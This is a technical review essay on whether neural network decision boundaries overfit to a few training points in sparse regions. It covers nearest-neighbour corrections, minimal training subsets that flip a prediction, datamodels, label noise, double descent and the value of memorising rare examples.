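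Schneider infers from this that mislabelled images still lie near images of their true class in feature space. *ANNE* (2024) describes the same pattern, in which wrongly labelled examples stand out as anomalies within clusters. In *An Embedding Is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels*, weighted voting among neighbours beat a linear layer trained to tolerate wrong labels. The features came from large models trained without labels, so the wrong labels couldn't have distorted them.

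The attacks make small changes to an image to push it into a chosen wrong class. Schneider expected neighbours to help because attacked images should lie closer to the boundary. On CIFAR-100, using neighbours raised VGG-13's accuracy under one attack from 9.1 to 13.2 per cent, but on ImageNet accuracy stayed near 1 per cent. Most of the attacked ImageNet images were probably too far past the boundary for a correction with w = 0.94 to move them back across it.

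### Other explanations for the gains

An overfitted boundary could explain why neighbours help, but so could averaging, because two classifiers that make different mistakes are often more accurate together than either is alone. For VGG-13 on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 50.5 per cent for the network, 44.8 per cent for the neighbours alone and 53.6 per cent for the best mixture. Averaging would produce this pattern even if neither classifier were overfitted.

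When Schneider looked for neighbours in the layer just before the output, accuracy rose by 0 to 0.7 points, while earlier layers gave gains of up to 1.9. This also suggests that a few training points had not misplaced the boundary in the final feature space. If they had, neighbours in that space should have helped most. Neural collapse may explain the small gains there, since an image's neighbours in that space nearly always belong to the class that the network already predicts. Neighbours in earlier layers add information that the later layers have discarded.

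*PCNN* describes a method that leaves a trained classifier unchanged and uses a separate image comparator to compare each new image with its nearest training images from the most likely classes. The method then uses the comparator's scores to reweight the classifier's. This improved accuracy on datasets of birds, cars and dogs, where classes differ in small details. Looking at training images at prediction time can help whether or not the boundary is overfitted.

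Ambiguous images could also explain the link between distance and error. A blurred photograph, or one showing both a cat and a dog, may be unlike any training image and hard to classify wherever the boundary runs. Ambiguity would then cause both its distance from its neighbours and its misclassification. Repeating the distance measurements on images that people classify without hesitation would help to separate the effect of ambiguity from that of the boundary's position.

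Schneider never removed a training point and trained again, so the claim that a few points determine the boundary's position is an inference. The inference is reasonable for a logistic output layer. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) shows a set of boundaries that are all plausible given the data, and they lie closer together after points are added near the boundary. *Exploring Adversarial Examples for Efficient Active Learning in Machine Learning Classifiers* (2021) gives theoretical guarantees for the related observation that nearest-neighbour and kernel methods do better when training points concentrate around the boundary. But the inference doesn't hold for every classifier, as the closest-centre example shows.

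### A one-dimensional model

Schneider also explains the correction with a simplified model. Points are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a point at x is blue with probability 1 − x and red otherwise. The best boundary is at 0.5, with blue on the left.

Suppose an unlucky training sample puts the boundary at 0.4 instead of 0.5. A new point at 0.4 is then a tie for the classifier, but a training point very close to it is blue with probability 0.6, so this neighbour tends to push the prediction in the right direction. In general, if the boundary is a distance c too far to the left, a neighbour beside it is blue with probability 0.5 + c. The neighbour therefore helps more the further the boundary is from 0.5, and the benefit shrinks to zero as the boundary approaches 0.5.

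The misplaced boundary changes the predictions for the 10 per cent of points between 0.4 and 0.5. It raises the error by only one percentage point, from 25 to 26 per cent, because many of those points would be wrong either way.

Neighbours don't help if both colours are equally likely at every position, because a neighbour's colour is then random. They also don't help if they are too far away to resemble the new point, which may be why a single neighbour often worked best in the CIFAR experiments. On CIFAR-100, VGG-13 gained 2.2 points with one neighbour and 1.4 with eight. Schneider attributes this to the sparseness of the space, where additional neighbours are less similar and more likely to belong to another class. According to *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, a single neighbour gives predictions that resist small deliberate changes if every point's label is certain, but any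 small fixed number of neighbours fails if labels are uncertain.

Every position in the model is equally likely, so the model has no sparse region. It shows how neighbours can correct a boundary that sampling error has displaced, and this correction would work just as well in dense data. The model therefore can't support the claim that low density caused the displacement.

### Boundaries in input space

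A region can be sparse in feature space without being equally sparse in input space. *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies how training changes the geometry of the map from inputs to features. Suppose the inputs between two classes occupy a stretch of length 1 and the network spreads them over a length of 10. The number of inputs stays the same, but their density falls to a tenth. The network may therefore create some of the sparseness around a boundary in feature space, as in neural collapse.

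Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, measured how much boundary there is in different parts of input space. They drew random points in a region and used a fast attack to check whether the boundary lay within a small distance ε of each. The share of points that passed the check estimates the volume of a thin layer around the boundary, relative to the whole region. If the boundary has surface area A, the layer's volume is about

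V ≈ 2εA

so comparing volumes at the same ε compares surface areas. A boundary that twists more has a larger area.

They measured the boundary around training images and around points on the boundary between pairs of images from different classes. To find each boundary point, they repeatedly halved the line segment between the two images, keeping the half in which the predicted class changed. They trained ten networks at each of several rates of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage overfitting.

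For convolutional networks, test accuracy was highest at or slightly above the dropout rate that minimised the boundary's area around training images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, this area was smallest at a rate of about 0.3, and accuracy peaked at 0.3 to 0.4. This fits low-density separation, since the better networks had less boundary close to the data. Between the classes, however, the boundary's area mostly increased with dropout, even while accuracy was improving. The more twisted boundary there evidently did not reduce accuracy, perhaps because few test images fall in that region.

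Burfitt and colleagues summarise their results as an inverse relationship between boundary volume and accuracy, but this relationship holds only around training images in convolutional networks. In fully connected networks, which have no special structure for images, the pattern varied with the dataset and the training algorithm. The sampled points were training images with random noise added to every pixel, so the measurements may not describe the boundary near new photographs.

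In *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022) took the 3,072 nearest neighbours from another class for each CIFAR-10 training image and found the weighted average of them that was closest to the image. They selected the 132 averages whose distance from the image was less than half the smallest distance between any two training images of different classes. Most looked like strongly blurred versions of the original image with no recognisable object, so Kienitz and colleagues placed them in the low-density region between classes.

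They reported that four ordinary networks gave 38 to 50 per cent of these blurred images a different class from the original, so a boundary lay between the two images in those cases. The networks were confident, with average probabilities between 0.65 and 0.91 for the predicted class. Versions trained to resist attacks gave a different class to only 6 to 21 per cent of the images, and three of the four were less confident. An input in a sparse region can therefore get a confident prediction even when it is close to a boundary in pixel space.

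Kienitz and colleagues also added such points to the training data. The 132 blurred images had no measurable effect on test accuracy, but a larger set of 26,608, chosen by a looser rule, did. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell if the added images had the original image's label and rose if they had the other class's label. On SVHN, a collection of house numbers, adding such images lowered accuracy with either label. The result for the 132 images suggests that a few extra points in a sparse region can leave overall accuracy unchanged, but it doesn't show whether they moved the boundary.

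## How many training points a prediction depends on

Schneider never tested the effect of removing training points, but other researchers have, usually to explain a single prediction. They look for the smallest set of training points whose removal before training would change that prediction. A related question is how few training labels would have to be different to change it.

The answer is easy to work out on a line. In the earlier example, class A ends at 3.9, class B starts at 6.1 and the maximum-margin boundary is at 5.0, so an input at 4.5 is classified as A. To change that prediction to B, the boundary has to move below 4.5, so A's rightmost point has to lie below 2.9. The smallest set therefore contains every A point from 2.9 upwards. An input at 4.9 depends only on the A points from 3.7 upwards.

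In many dimensions there is no such shortcut, and trying every set is infeasible. A collection of 6,920 training texts contains 24 million pairs, 55 billion triples and about 7 × 10³¹ sets of ten, and each set would need its own training run. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, point out that a close variant of the problem is NP-hard even for linear regression, so no known method is fast in every case.

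### Ranking points by influence

Yang, Jain and Wallace replaced the search with a ranking. For a logistic regression, the influence formula estimates how much the removal of each training point would change the predicted probability for the input. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute this estimate for every training point.
2. Sort the points so that those whose removal would move the probability furthest towards the other class come first.
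3. Add up the estimates from the top until the total would carry the probability across the threshold, usually 0.5. The points counted so far are the candidate set. If the total never gets that far, the search has failed.
4. Remove the candidate set, train again and check whether the prediction changes.

A refined version adjusts the weights as if the candidate set had already been removed, recomputes the estimates for its members and looks for a smaller set among them. It takes 2.3 passes on average. For movie reviews with word counts as features, it reduced the average set from 247 reviews to 151.

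The table gives the refined version's results on five two-class tasks. Each cell has the figure for word counts first, then the one for features from BERT, a language model.

| Task | Training texts | Set found | Change confirmed by retraining | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 6,920 | 78%, 79% | 78%, 72% | 151, 303 |
| Essays | 11,678 | 12%, 9% | 11%, 8% | 134, 135 |
| Emotions | 9,025 | 91%, 83% | 91%, 71% | 345, 327 |
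| Hate speech | 9,632 | 67%, 53% | 60%, 44% | 415, 239 |
| Tweets | 18,000 | 99%, 90% | 91%, 68% | 177, 569 |

The average set contains between 1 and 4.4 per cent of the training data. These averages exclude inputs for which the search failed, which may depend on far more points. On the other hand, the size of each confirmed set is only an upper bound, because retraining shows that the set can change the prediction but not that it is the smallest set that can.

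The low figures for essays are probably due more to the imbalance in the labels than to the boundary. Only the top 10 per cent of essays counted as an "A", so nearly all the training data supported the opposite prediction. The hate speech data were about as unbalanced, but Yang, Jain and Wallace lowered the threshold to 0.25 for them, which makes predictions easier to change.

As expected, set size was related to confidence, but some confident predictions had small sets. The predicted probability reflects how far the input is from the current boundary, while set size also depends on how firmly the rest of the training data hold that boundary in place.

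In two cases, removing a single training point corrected a mistaken prediction. In the first, the model had classified a favourable film review as negative. The review praised the film for rising above a plot about sex, drugs and show tunes. Removing one negative training review, which complained about a mixture of sex, psychology, drugs and philosophy, changed the prediction to positive. In the second, removing one training essay about the mood of a memoir changed the predicted grade of an essay about a cyclist to an "A", the grade that human markers had given it.

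### Why a ranking can miss the smallest set

Suppose class A has two points at 5.5 instead of one, so the maximum-margin boundary is at 5.8. Removing either point leaves the boundary where it is, but removing both moves it back to 5.0. A method that scores points one at a time would give both a score of zero.

Hu and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression. If the training set contains c identical copies of a point with leverage h, removing all the copies has

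c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. With h = 0.2, the effect is 2.7 times as large for two copies and 16 times as large for four. For points with low leverage, the ratio is close to c and simple addition works well. Points in a sparse gap can have high leverage (0.88 for the point at 5.5 in the logistic regression example), so rankings are least reliable for the points that matter most to claims about sparse regions.

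Removing a second influential point can also partly cancel the effect of removing the first. Hu and colleagues found that it helps to remove one point at a time and recompute all the scores after each removal. This takes longer, but it also improved results for classification and neural networks.

### Changing labels instead of removing points

Changing a training point's label usually affects the model more than removing the point. In logistic regression, a point with feature vector z, label y and predicted probability p contributes (p − y)z to the gradient of the loss. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, removing the point removes a contribution of size 0.01z. Changing the label replaces that contribution with one of size 0.99z in the opposite direction, so the total change is z, 100 times as large.

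Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, adapted the ranking method to relabelling. For essays, they found a set of training points to relabel for 76 to 77 per cent of test inputs, compared with 9 to 12 per cent for removals. Retraining confirmed the change for only about 40 per cent of test inputs for essays, and for 39 to 87 per cent across their five datasets. They claim in the abstract that relabelling fewer than 2 per cent of the training points can always change a prediction, but these figures show at most that it often can.

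As the share of deliberately added wrong labels in a training set rose from 0 to 30 per cent, it took clearly fewer training points on average to overturn a prediction, while accuracy hardly declined.

### The same features with different classifiers

In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) kept the features fixed and changed the classifier. The features came from DeBERTa, a language model they had trained further on about 6,900 examples to recognise toxic statements. They applied the refined ranking method to logistic regression and a simple greedy search to the other classifiers.

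| Classifier | Test inputs with a confirmed set | Median set size |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 26% | 33 |
| Nearest neighbours | 100% | 211 |
| Closest cluster centre | 100% | 6,377 |

The figure for logistic regression covers only the quarter of inputs for which the method worked, so it isn't comparable with the figures for nearest neighbours and cluster centres. Changing a prediction took about 3 per cent of the training set with nearest neighbours and about 92 per cent with cluster centres, yet both classifiers were within 1 per cent of the original network's accuracy. The number of training points a prediction depends on can therefore differ by a factor of 30 between classifiers that are about equally accurate.

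On a second task, which had three classes and more than half a million examples, the median for nearest neighbours was only 77.5. The ranking method proposed a set for 90 per cent of inputs and would have seemed to work well without the final check, but retraining confirmed fewer than one in 200. Su and colleagues attribute the failures to its threshold, which makes sense only for two classes.

In all these text experiments, the features stayed the same when points were removed. DeBERTa had learned its features from the points that Su and colleagues later removed. The set sizes therefore don't include any effect that training points have on predictions through the feature extractor.

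### Datamodels for deep networks

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did retrain whole networks. A datamodel is a formula that predicts a network's output for one test image from the list of training images that the network saw. For CIFAR-10, they fitted the formulas as follows:

1. Draw a random half of the 50,000 training images and train a small ResNet on it.
2. Record the score gap for the test image, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. A negative gap means that the network misclassifies the image.
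3. Repeat this with new random halves until there are 300,000 networks.
4. Fit a weight θⱼ for each training image j, so that the gap of a network trained on the set S is approximately

gap(S) ≈ θ₀ + Σ θⱼ

where the sum runs over the images in S. The fit minimises the average squared error plus λΣ|θⱼ|, a penalty that sets a weight to zero unless the data clearly support another value. The same networks serve for all 10,000 test images. Each took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, or about 59 days of processor time in total.

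A simple sum describes the outcome of training a deep network surprisingly well. For new random halves, the predicted gaps had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the true gaps, averaged over 100 networks. Random halves also reduce the problem with duplicates, because about a quarter of them contain the first of two similar images without the second.

Most training images have no measurable effect on a given prediction. When Ilyas and colleagues removed up to 2,560 images with zero weight, the gap hardly changed. *STRIDE* (2026) reports a similar result on several datasets, where a small fraction of the training examples accounted for most of the influence on a prediction.

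### Data support on CIFAR-10

The data support of a test image is the smallest set of training images whose removal makes networks misclassify it on average, meaning their average score gap falls below zero. Ilyas and colleagues estimated it for 300 random test images. For each one, they removed the training images with the highest weights, in numbers doubling from 10 to 1,280, trained 20 networks for each number, and interpolated to find where the average gap reached zero. When they removed exactly that many images and retrained, the networks misclassified only 67 per cent of the test images. They therefore enlarged every set by a fifth, which raised the share to 92 per cent.

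Half of the test images had an estimated data support of at most 250 images, over a quarter had one of fewer than 100, and a fifth had one of fewer than 40. Ilyas and colleagues give 250 images as 0.4 per cent of the training set, but 250 out of 50,000 is 0.5 per cent. The 0.4 per cent figure fits their introduction, where they give the median as fewer than 200 images.

Networks trained on all the images had an accuracy of 93 per cent, so a random sample of 300 test images should contain about 21 that they misclassify before any training images are removed. If the sample included these images, they would make up about a third of those with a support of fewer than 40.

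Mislabelling training images was again more effective than removing them. For half of the test images, mislabelling 35 training images (0.07 per cent of the training set) as the strongest competing class was enough to change the prediction.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried choosing the images by distance in feature space, by the influence formula for the output layer alone, and by a method that adds up how much each training image helped during training. Even with the best of these, more than 600 images had to be removed to change the predictions for a fifth of the test images, compared with 40 for datamodels. Part of the reason may be that training images affect predictions largely through the feature extractor, as in the example of the hairless cat. An influence formula that covers only the output layer doesn't measure that effect.

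More recent removal tests don't give a directly comparable median. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, removed fixed numbers of training points from CIFAR-10, from a collection of clothing images and from a text dataset used with BERT. They reported what share of predictions became wrong at each number. This is a good way to compare attribution methods, but it doesn't estimate the smallest set whose removal would change the prediction for each input.

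### Why a third of the images can be redundant

A result from Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, seems to suggest the opposite. They counted how often a network "forgets" each training image, meaning the network classifies it correctly at one appearance during training and wrongly at the next. In all five runs on CIFAR-10, the network never forgot 15,628 of the images (31 per cent) once it had learned them. These were mostly easy pictures, such as a plane against a clear sky.

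Toneva and colleagues then removed the least forgotten images and trained again from scratch. Accuracy was about the same when they removed 30 per cent of the training set, and fell by less than 0.2 percentage points when they removed 35 per cent. Random removals lowered accuracy more. In the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, dropping a random quarter of the images reduced it from 93.0 to 91.8 per cent.

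A network can do without 15,000 images, while 250 others may decide a prediction. These results are compatible because Toneva and colleagues removed the images that seemed to matter least overall, while Ilyas and colleagues removed those that mattered most for one test image. Toneva and colleagues compare the often forgotten images to support vectors, the only points whose removal can move a maximum-margin boundary.

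The two experiments also measured different outcomes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is an average over 10,000 test images, so one changed prediction alters it by 0.01 percentage points. Each test image has its own data support, and removing that support mainly affects similar images. When Ilyas and colleagues removed groups of related training images, the score gaps changed for the 100 most closely related test images, but the average over the whole test set barely changed.

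Equal accuracy doesn't imply equal predictions either. When Toneva and colleagues removed 30 per cent of the images, some predictions may well have changed, with new mistakes and new successes cancelling out.

The images that a network forgets most often aren't all valuable. When Toneva and colleagues randomised 20 per cent of the labels, the network forgot the mislabelled images most often. On the original data, removing 5,000 images generally did more harm the more often the network had forgotten them, but this trend reversed for the most forgotten ones. Some of these may have been mislabelled or too unusual to be useful.

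Images that are important for single predictions make a poor training set on their own. Tailor and colleagues trained networks on only 500 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 30.8 per cent with random images and 23.2 per cent with images chosen by an influence estimate, partly because that choice left the classes unbalanced. A method designed to choose images that are informative as a group reached 35.3 per cent.

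### Changes that happen by chance

Two networks trained on the same images give different predictions for some inputs, because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. A random seed is the number that determines these choices. If a prediction changes after the removal of 100 images, a new seed alone might have changed it too. (Logistic regression with regularisation has a single best solution, so the results on text features don't have this problem.)

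Bae, Lin and colleagues controlled for variation between random seeds in their removal test in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024). They used only test inputs that networks with five different seeds had all classified correctly. After each removal, they trained with three seeds and averaged the results. They found that every attribution method they tested was much worse at predicting the effect of removing one training point than that of removing many. A likely reason is that the effect of a single point is smaller than the difference between two seeds.

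Removing equally many random points shows how often predictions change by chance. Without this control, chance changes can accumulate over repeated retraining. Tailor and colleagues tried increasingly large sets of training points to remove for each input and stopped at the first wrong prediction. If every retraining had a 2 per cent chance of producing a wrong prediction by chance alone, trying ten set sizes would produce at least one for about 18 per cent of inputs. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a similar control for image generators, where removing random training images reduced the similarity between the original and regenerated pictures by 2 to 3 per cent.

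Ilyas and colleagues averaged the results of 20 networks for each removal, so random variation between training runs has little effect on their estimates. But if an image's average score gap is just above zero, many individual networks probably already misclassify it. A small data support for such an image mostly confirms that it was already close to being misclassified on average.

### How to link set size to density

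These studies show that many predictions depend on few training points. None of them measured the density around the test inputs, so they don't show whether this is more common in sparse regions.

For some classifiers, the link follows from the way they work. If a classifier uses only the nearest neighbour, the smallest set consists of all the training points of the predicted class that are closer to the input than any point of another class. Let r be the distance to the nearest point of another class, and let f be the density of the predicted class, as a share of all n training points. The set then contains about

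n · f · V · rᵈ

points, where V is again the volume of a ball of radius one in d dimensions. For the maximum-margin boundary on a line, an input at a distance t from the boundary depends on the points within 2t of the edge of its class, or about 2tnf points. Both numbers shrink as the density falls, but they also shrink as the input gets closer to the boundary. An input very close to the boundary can have a small set even in a dense region.

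An experiment therefore has to separate density from distance to the boundary. For CIFAR-10, much of the material already exists, because Ilyas and colleagues published their datamodels and the outputs of about four million networks. The experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Estimate the data support of every test image from the weights alone, by adding up the largest weights until their sum exceeds the average score gap. For the 300 images that Ilyas and colleagues had tested by retraining, this shortcut agreed closely with the full method.
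2. Train several networks on the whole training set. In each one, measure how far every test image is from its nearest training images and from the decision boundary.
3. Compare test images that are equally far from the boundary. If sparseness matters in itself, those with more distant neighbours should have a smaller data support.
4. Remove some of the training images around a few chosen test images, and estimate their data support again with several seeds. As a control, remove equally many images elsewhere.

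The relation may be weak, since removing the nearest images in feature space was a poor way to change a prediction. The last step should also include measuring how far the boundary moves and how many other test predictions change, because these can't be inferred from a small data support.

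## When this dependence is overfitting

A boundary that depends on a few training points is overfitted only if those points worsen its predictions on new data. Neural networks can overfit this way, since they can learn labels that carry no information.

### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained standard image networks with unchanged settings. The networks fitted all the labels, but their test error was about 90 per cent, the rate for guessing among ten classes. When each label was instead randomised with probability p, the networks again fitted every label, and the test error rose towards 90 per cent as p approached 1.

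The networks began to fit images of random pixels sooner than real images with random labels. This is probably because real images of the same kind lie close together in feature space, and the network has to separate them before it can give them different labels.

This is pure overfitting, because each label fixes the prediction around its own image and gives no information about new ones. But the same networks have a low test error when the labels are right. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if the networks could represent only simple rules, their training and test errors would have to be similar, and random labels would cause a high training error. Random labels don't cause a high training error, so a restriction to simple rules can't be what makes the networks accurate on real labels. Explicit regularisation doesn't explain it either, because the networks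 could usually still fit random labels well with it and often generalised well without it.

*From Approximation to Emergence* adds that the result shows only that the architecture of deep networks isn't enough to explain why they generalise, not that they can't. For the claim about sparse regions, the experiment proves that a network can overfit, but whether a particular boundary is overfitted depends on the labels it was fitted to.

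### Where wrong labels do most harm

If the boundary depends mainly on the few points beside it, wrong labels there should do more harm than elsewhere. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) found the opposite in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*. They generated two-dimensional points from up to ten Gaussian classes, some overlapping, with 100 training points per class, then changed some of the labels and trained a small network with five random seeds.

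Oyen and colleagues found that when every point was equally likely to be mislabelled, and every wrong class was equally likely, accuracy stayed high until the share of wrong labels approached (c − 1)/c, where c is the number of classes. With ten classes this limit is 90 per cent, because below that limit the right label is still the most common one in each region. If all the mislabelled points in a class get the same wrong label, the limit is 50 per cent. But when the team concentrated the wrong labels on the points farthest from the true boundaries, accuracy fell significantly with only 10 or 20 per cent of the labels wrong.

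When label errors are concentrated in one region, they can outnumber the correct labels there, and the network then draws a new boundary around the region. Accuracy falls most where the labels used to be clear. Reversing a prediction that is right 99 per cent of the time lowers accuracy in that region by 98 percentage points, while reversing one that is right 60 per cent of the time lowers it by only 20. Predictions near the boundary between overlapping classes are often uncertain in this second way.

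This shows that the points nearest the boundary aren't necessarily the most harmful to mislabel. It isn't a direct test of sparse gaps, since a boundary between overlapping Gaussian classes can run through dense data.

On CIFAR-10, Oyen and colleagues compared four methods for training with wrong labels. In one condition, every image in a class had the same chance of a wrong label. In the other, the chance depended on how much the image looked like those of another class, using a simple measure that required no training. With 20 per cent of the labels wrong and two possible wrong classes for each image, accuracy differed between the conditions by about one percentage point or less. With 40 per cent wrong, accuracy was 2 to 8 points lower when the errors depended on the image.

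### Fragmented boundaries

The best evidence for overfitting comes from networks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network is just large enough to fit all its training data. As a network gets larger, its test error sometimes falls, rises to a peak near this threshold, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent.

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, examined the boundaries around this peak. They trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data, with random wrong labels on 20 per cent of the training images. The error peaked at a width of about 10, compared with 64 for the standard network. They then took the plane through three images, computed the network's prediction at many points on it and counted the separate regions. The average count over 1,000 planes rose sharply near the threshold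 and was much lower for very narrow and very wide networks. With the original labels there was only a small peak, at a width of about 7, and no pronounced double descent.

The fragments were also unstable. Two networks with different starting weights agreed least near the threshold, and the same happened when Somepalli and colleagues fixed the starting weights and varied the training sample. At this size, the boundary depends heavily on which images are in the sample and the test error is high, as we would expect if Schneider's claim is right.

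The standard-width network fits nearly all the same wrong labels with fewer fragments and a lower test error, so fitting those labels doesn't require the extra fragments. Somepalli and colleagues also measured the distance from each training image to the edge of its region in random directions. As the width increased beyond 10, this distance grew, even for mislabelled images, while the test error fell. They concluded that the peak in the error comes mostly from unnecessary fragments, and much less from the regions around the mislabelled images.

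But random directions in pixel space rarely lead to anything like a real image, so a large region in those directions may do little harm. Gamba, Englesson and colleagues instead used slightly altered copies of the training images in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022). Large networks confidently gave the wrong label both to mislabelled images and to their altered copies. In a second experiment, they mislabelled 80 per cent of the training images in 20 of CIFAR-100's classes. As the networks grew, the test error still fell a second time for the other 80 classes, but not for the 20 corrupted ones. A large network can therefore overfit badly around its mislabelled images while its average accuracy improves.

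It is unclear how often the fragmentation occurs outside such experiments. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out that suitable regularisation, including early stopping, should remove double descent, and that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. Results from a network that can only just fit a training set with 20 per cent wrong labels are therefore a poor guide to those models.

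### Different boundaries with the same accuracy

Elsewhere, large changes in the boundary have had no measurable effect on accuracy. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, constructed 10,000 points with 100 features, two of which revealed the class:

- **The first feature** was ε for one class and −ε for the other, where ε is a small number.
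- **The second feature** took values 20 apart for one class, with the values of the other class halfway between them. The classes therefore alternated along this feature in narrow bands, 10 apart.

The other 98 features were noise. With ε below 0.2, the network barely used the first feature and separated the bands one by one. With ε above 0.5, it switched to a single, nearly flat boundary across the first feature. Shifting the training points by a few tenths of a unit produced a very different function, even though the bands were 10 units apart. Test accuracy was 100 per cent in both cases, and other random seeds gave the same result.

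Both rules are right for every input the data source can produce, so the test error can't depend on which one the network learns. The rules disagree on inputs whose first feature indicates one class and whose second indicates the other, but no such input occurs in this data. If some appeared later, the error on them would depend on which rule the network had learned.

In a second experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues changed far fewer points. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, picked 100 of its 50,000 training images at random, and altered each just enough to reach the boundary. They kept the original labels and trained the network a little further. The boundary moved much farther away from these 100 images in the direction of the alteration, and changed far less around 1,000 others. Test accuracy was 90 per cent both before and after. (Because they continued to train an existing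 network, the result doesn't show how much a network trained from scratch would depend on the 100 images.)

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved that a boundary can classify new data well and still be badly placed in the space between clusters. In their theorem, the inputs form k round Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, and all points in a cluster have the same label. The cluster centres have length √d and are almost at right angles to each other. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of the inputs if positive and zero otherwise.

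Suppose n training examples come from k tight clusters in d dimensions, and n is at least k(ln d)². For 20 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, that is about 1,700 examples, or 85 per cluster. Once the average training loss falls below 1/n, further training leads to a network that classifies almost all new inputs correctly, regardless of its number of hidden units. Apart from the logarithmic factor, any learner needs at least this many examples, because it can't infer the label of a cluster without an example from it.

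A small change to the input can reverse the same network's prediction. The clusters are about √(2d) apart, but if both labels are reasonably common, a change of length proportional to √(d/k) is enough for almost any input. The same direction works for all of these inputs, apart from its sign. The required change gets shorter as k grows because the network's score adds up evidence from all k cluster directions. A step of length s along each direction changes the score in proportion to sk, but the directions are at right angles, so the total length of the change is only s√k.

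Frei and colleagues also constructed a network with one hidden unit per cluster that is just as accurate and withstands input changes of up to √d/8. So training produces a boundary much closer to the data than necessary. This is a serious weakness against an attacker, but it isn't overfitting, because ordinary new inputs rarely fall between the two boundaries. The theorem doesn't cover training sets with wrong labels.

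A simple-looking boundary is weaker evidence against overfitting. *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component* plots the boundary between cats and dogs in VGG19 along the two directions in which the features vary most. The boundary is complicated when training accuracy is around 99 per cent, and almost straight by the end of training. But the output layer can only produce flat boundaries in its feature space, even for random labels, so any overfitting would be in the feature extractor. The network classified every training image correctly but still misclassified about 13 per cent of the test images of cats.

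### Why an exact fit can be harmless

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a model can safely be flexible enough to fit noise if it prefers simple solutions. His example is a polynomial with many terms:

f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … 

Training minimises the error on the data plus a penalty Σγʲwⱼ², where γ is greater than 1, so higher powers are penalised more. If the data lie on a straight line, the model fits a straight line, even though it could fit pure noise with its higher powers. Wilson calls this preference for lower powers a soft inductive bias, and argues that large neural networks have a soft inductive bias too.

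A standard bound makes this precise. Choose a code for describing classifiers before looking at the data, and let C be the number of bits that the trained classifier takes up in that code. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The formula doesn't include the number of parameters. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a classifier that makes no training errors and takes up 4,000 bits has a test error of at most 17 per cent. Random labels in ten classes for 50,000 images take about 166,000 bits to describe, which puts the bound above 100 per cent, so it correctly guarantees nothing. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6 per cent for an actual CIFAR-10 model with millions of parameters.

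In the same bound, memorising an exception takes about 19 bits, 16 to specify one image out of 50,000 and 3 to specify one of the nine other labels. Adding 19 bits to 4,000 hardly changes the guarantee, so a classifier can fit a few odd examples exactly and still be simple.

Fitting wrong labels is harmless only in a relative sense. Wilson reports that accuracy falls steadily as the share of altered labels rises, in both neural networks and Gaussian processes, an older kind of model that can also fit every label. The bound is an upper limit, and a classifier that ignored the wrong labels might do better.

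### When memorising a single example helps

A training set can contain a correct example that resembles no other, such as the only photograph of a hairless cat. Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that a model may need to fit such examples to reach the best accuracy. His argument applies to data with a long tail, meaning many rare subgroups that together make up a substantial share of the inputs.

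Suppose that 1,000 subgroups each make up 1 in 10,000 inputs, or 10 per cent of all inputs together, and that the training set has 10,000 examples. The subgroups will typically appear this often:

| Examples in the training set | Number of subgroups | Share of new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | 3.7% |
| One | 368 | 3.7% |
| Two | 184 | 1.8% |
| Three or more | 80 | 0.8% |

A learner can learn nothing about the first row, and what it learns about the second depends entirely on single examples. If there are ten equally likely classes and the rest of the data don't help with these subgroups, a learner that ignores isolated examples gets 10 per cent of the second row's inputs right. A learner that memorises those examples can get nearly all of the row's inputs right, which lowers its overall error by about 3.3 percentage points.

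Feldman's general result has the same form. If τ is the average frequency of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once in the training set, then a learner's expected error exceeds the lowest possible one by at least

τ × (expected number of such single examples that it gets wrong)

Here τ is 1/10,000. In long-tailed data, τ is typically on the order of 1/n, and there are enough single examples for their total effect to matter. If the isolated examples were inputs that occur once in ten million, τ would be tiny and memorising them would gain almost nothing.

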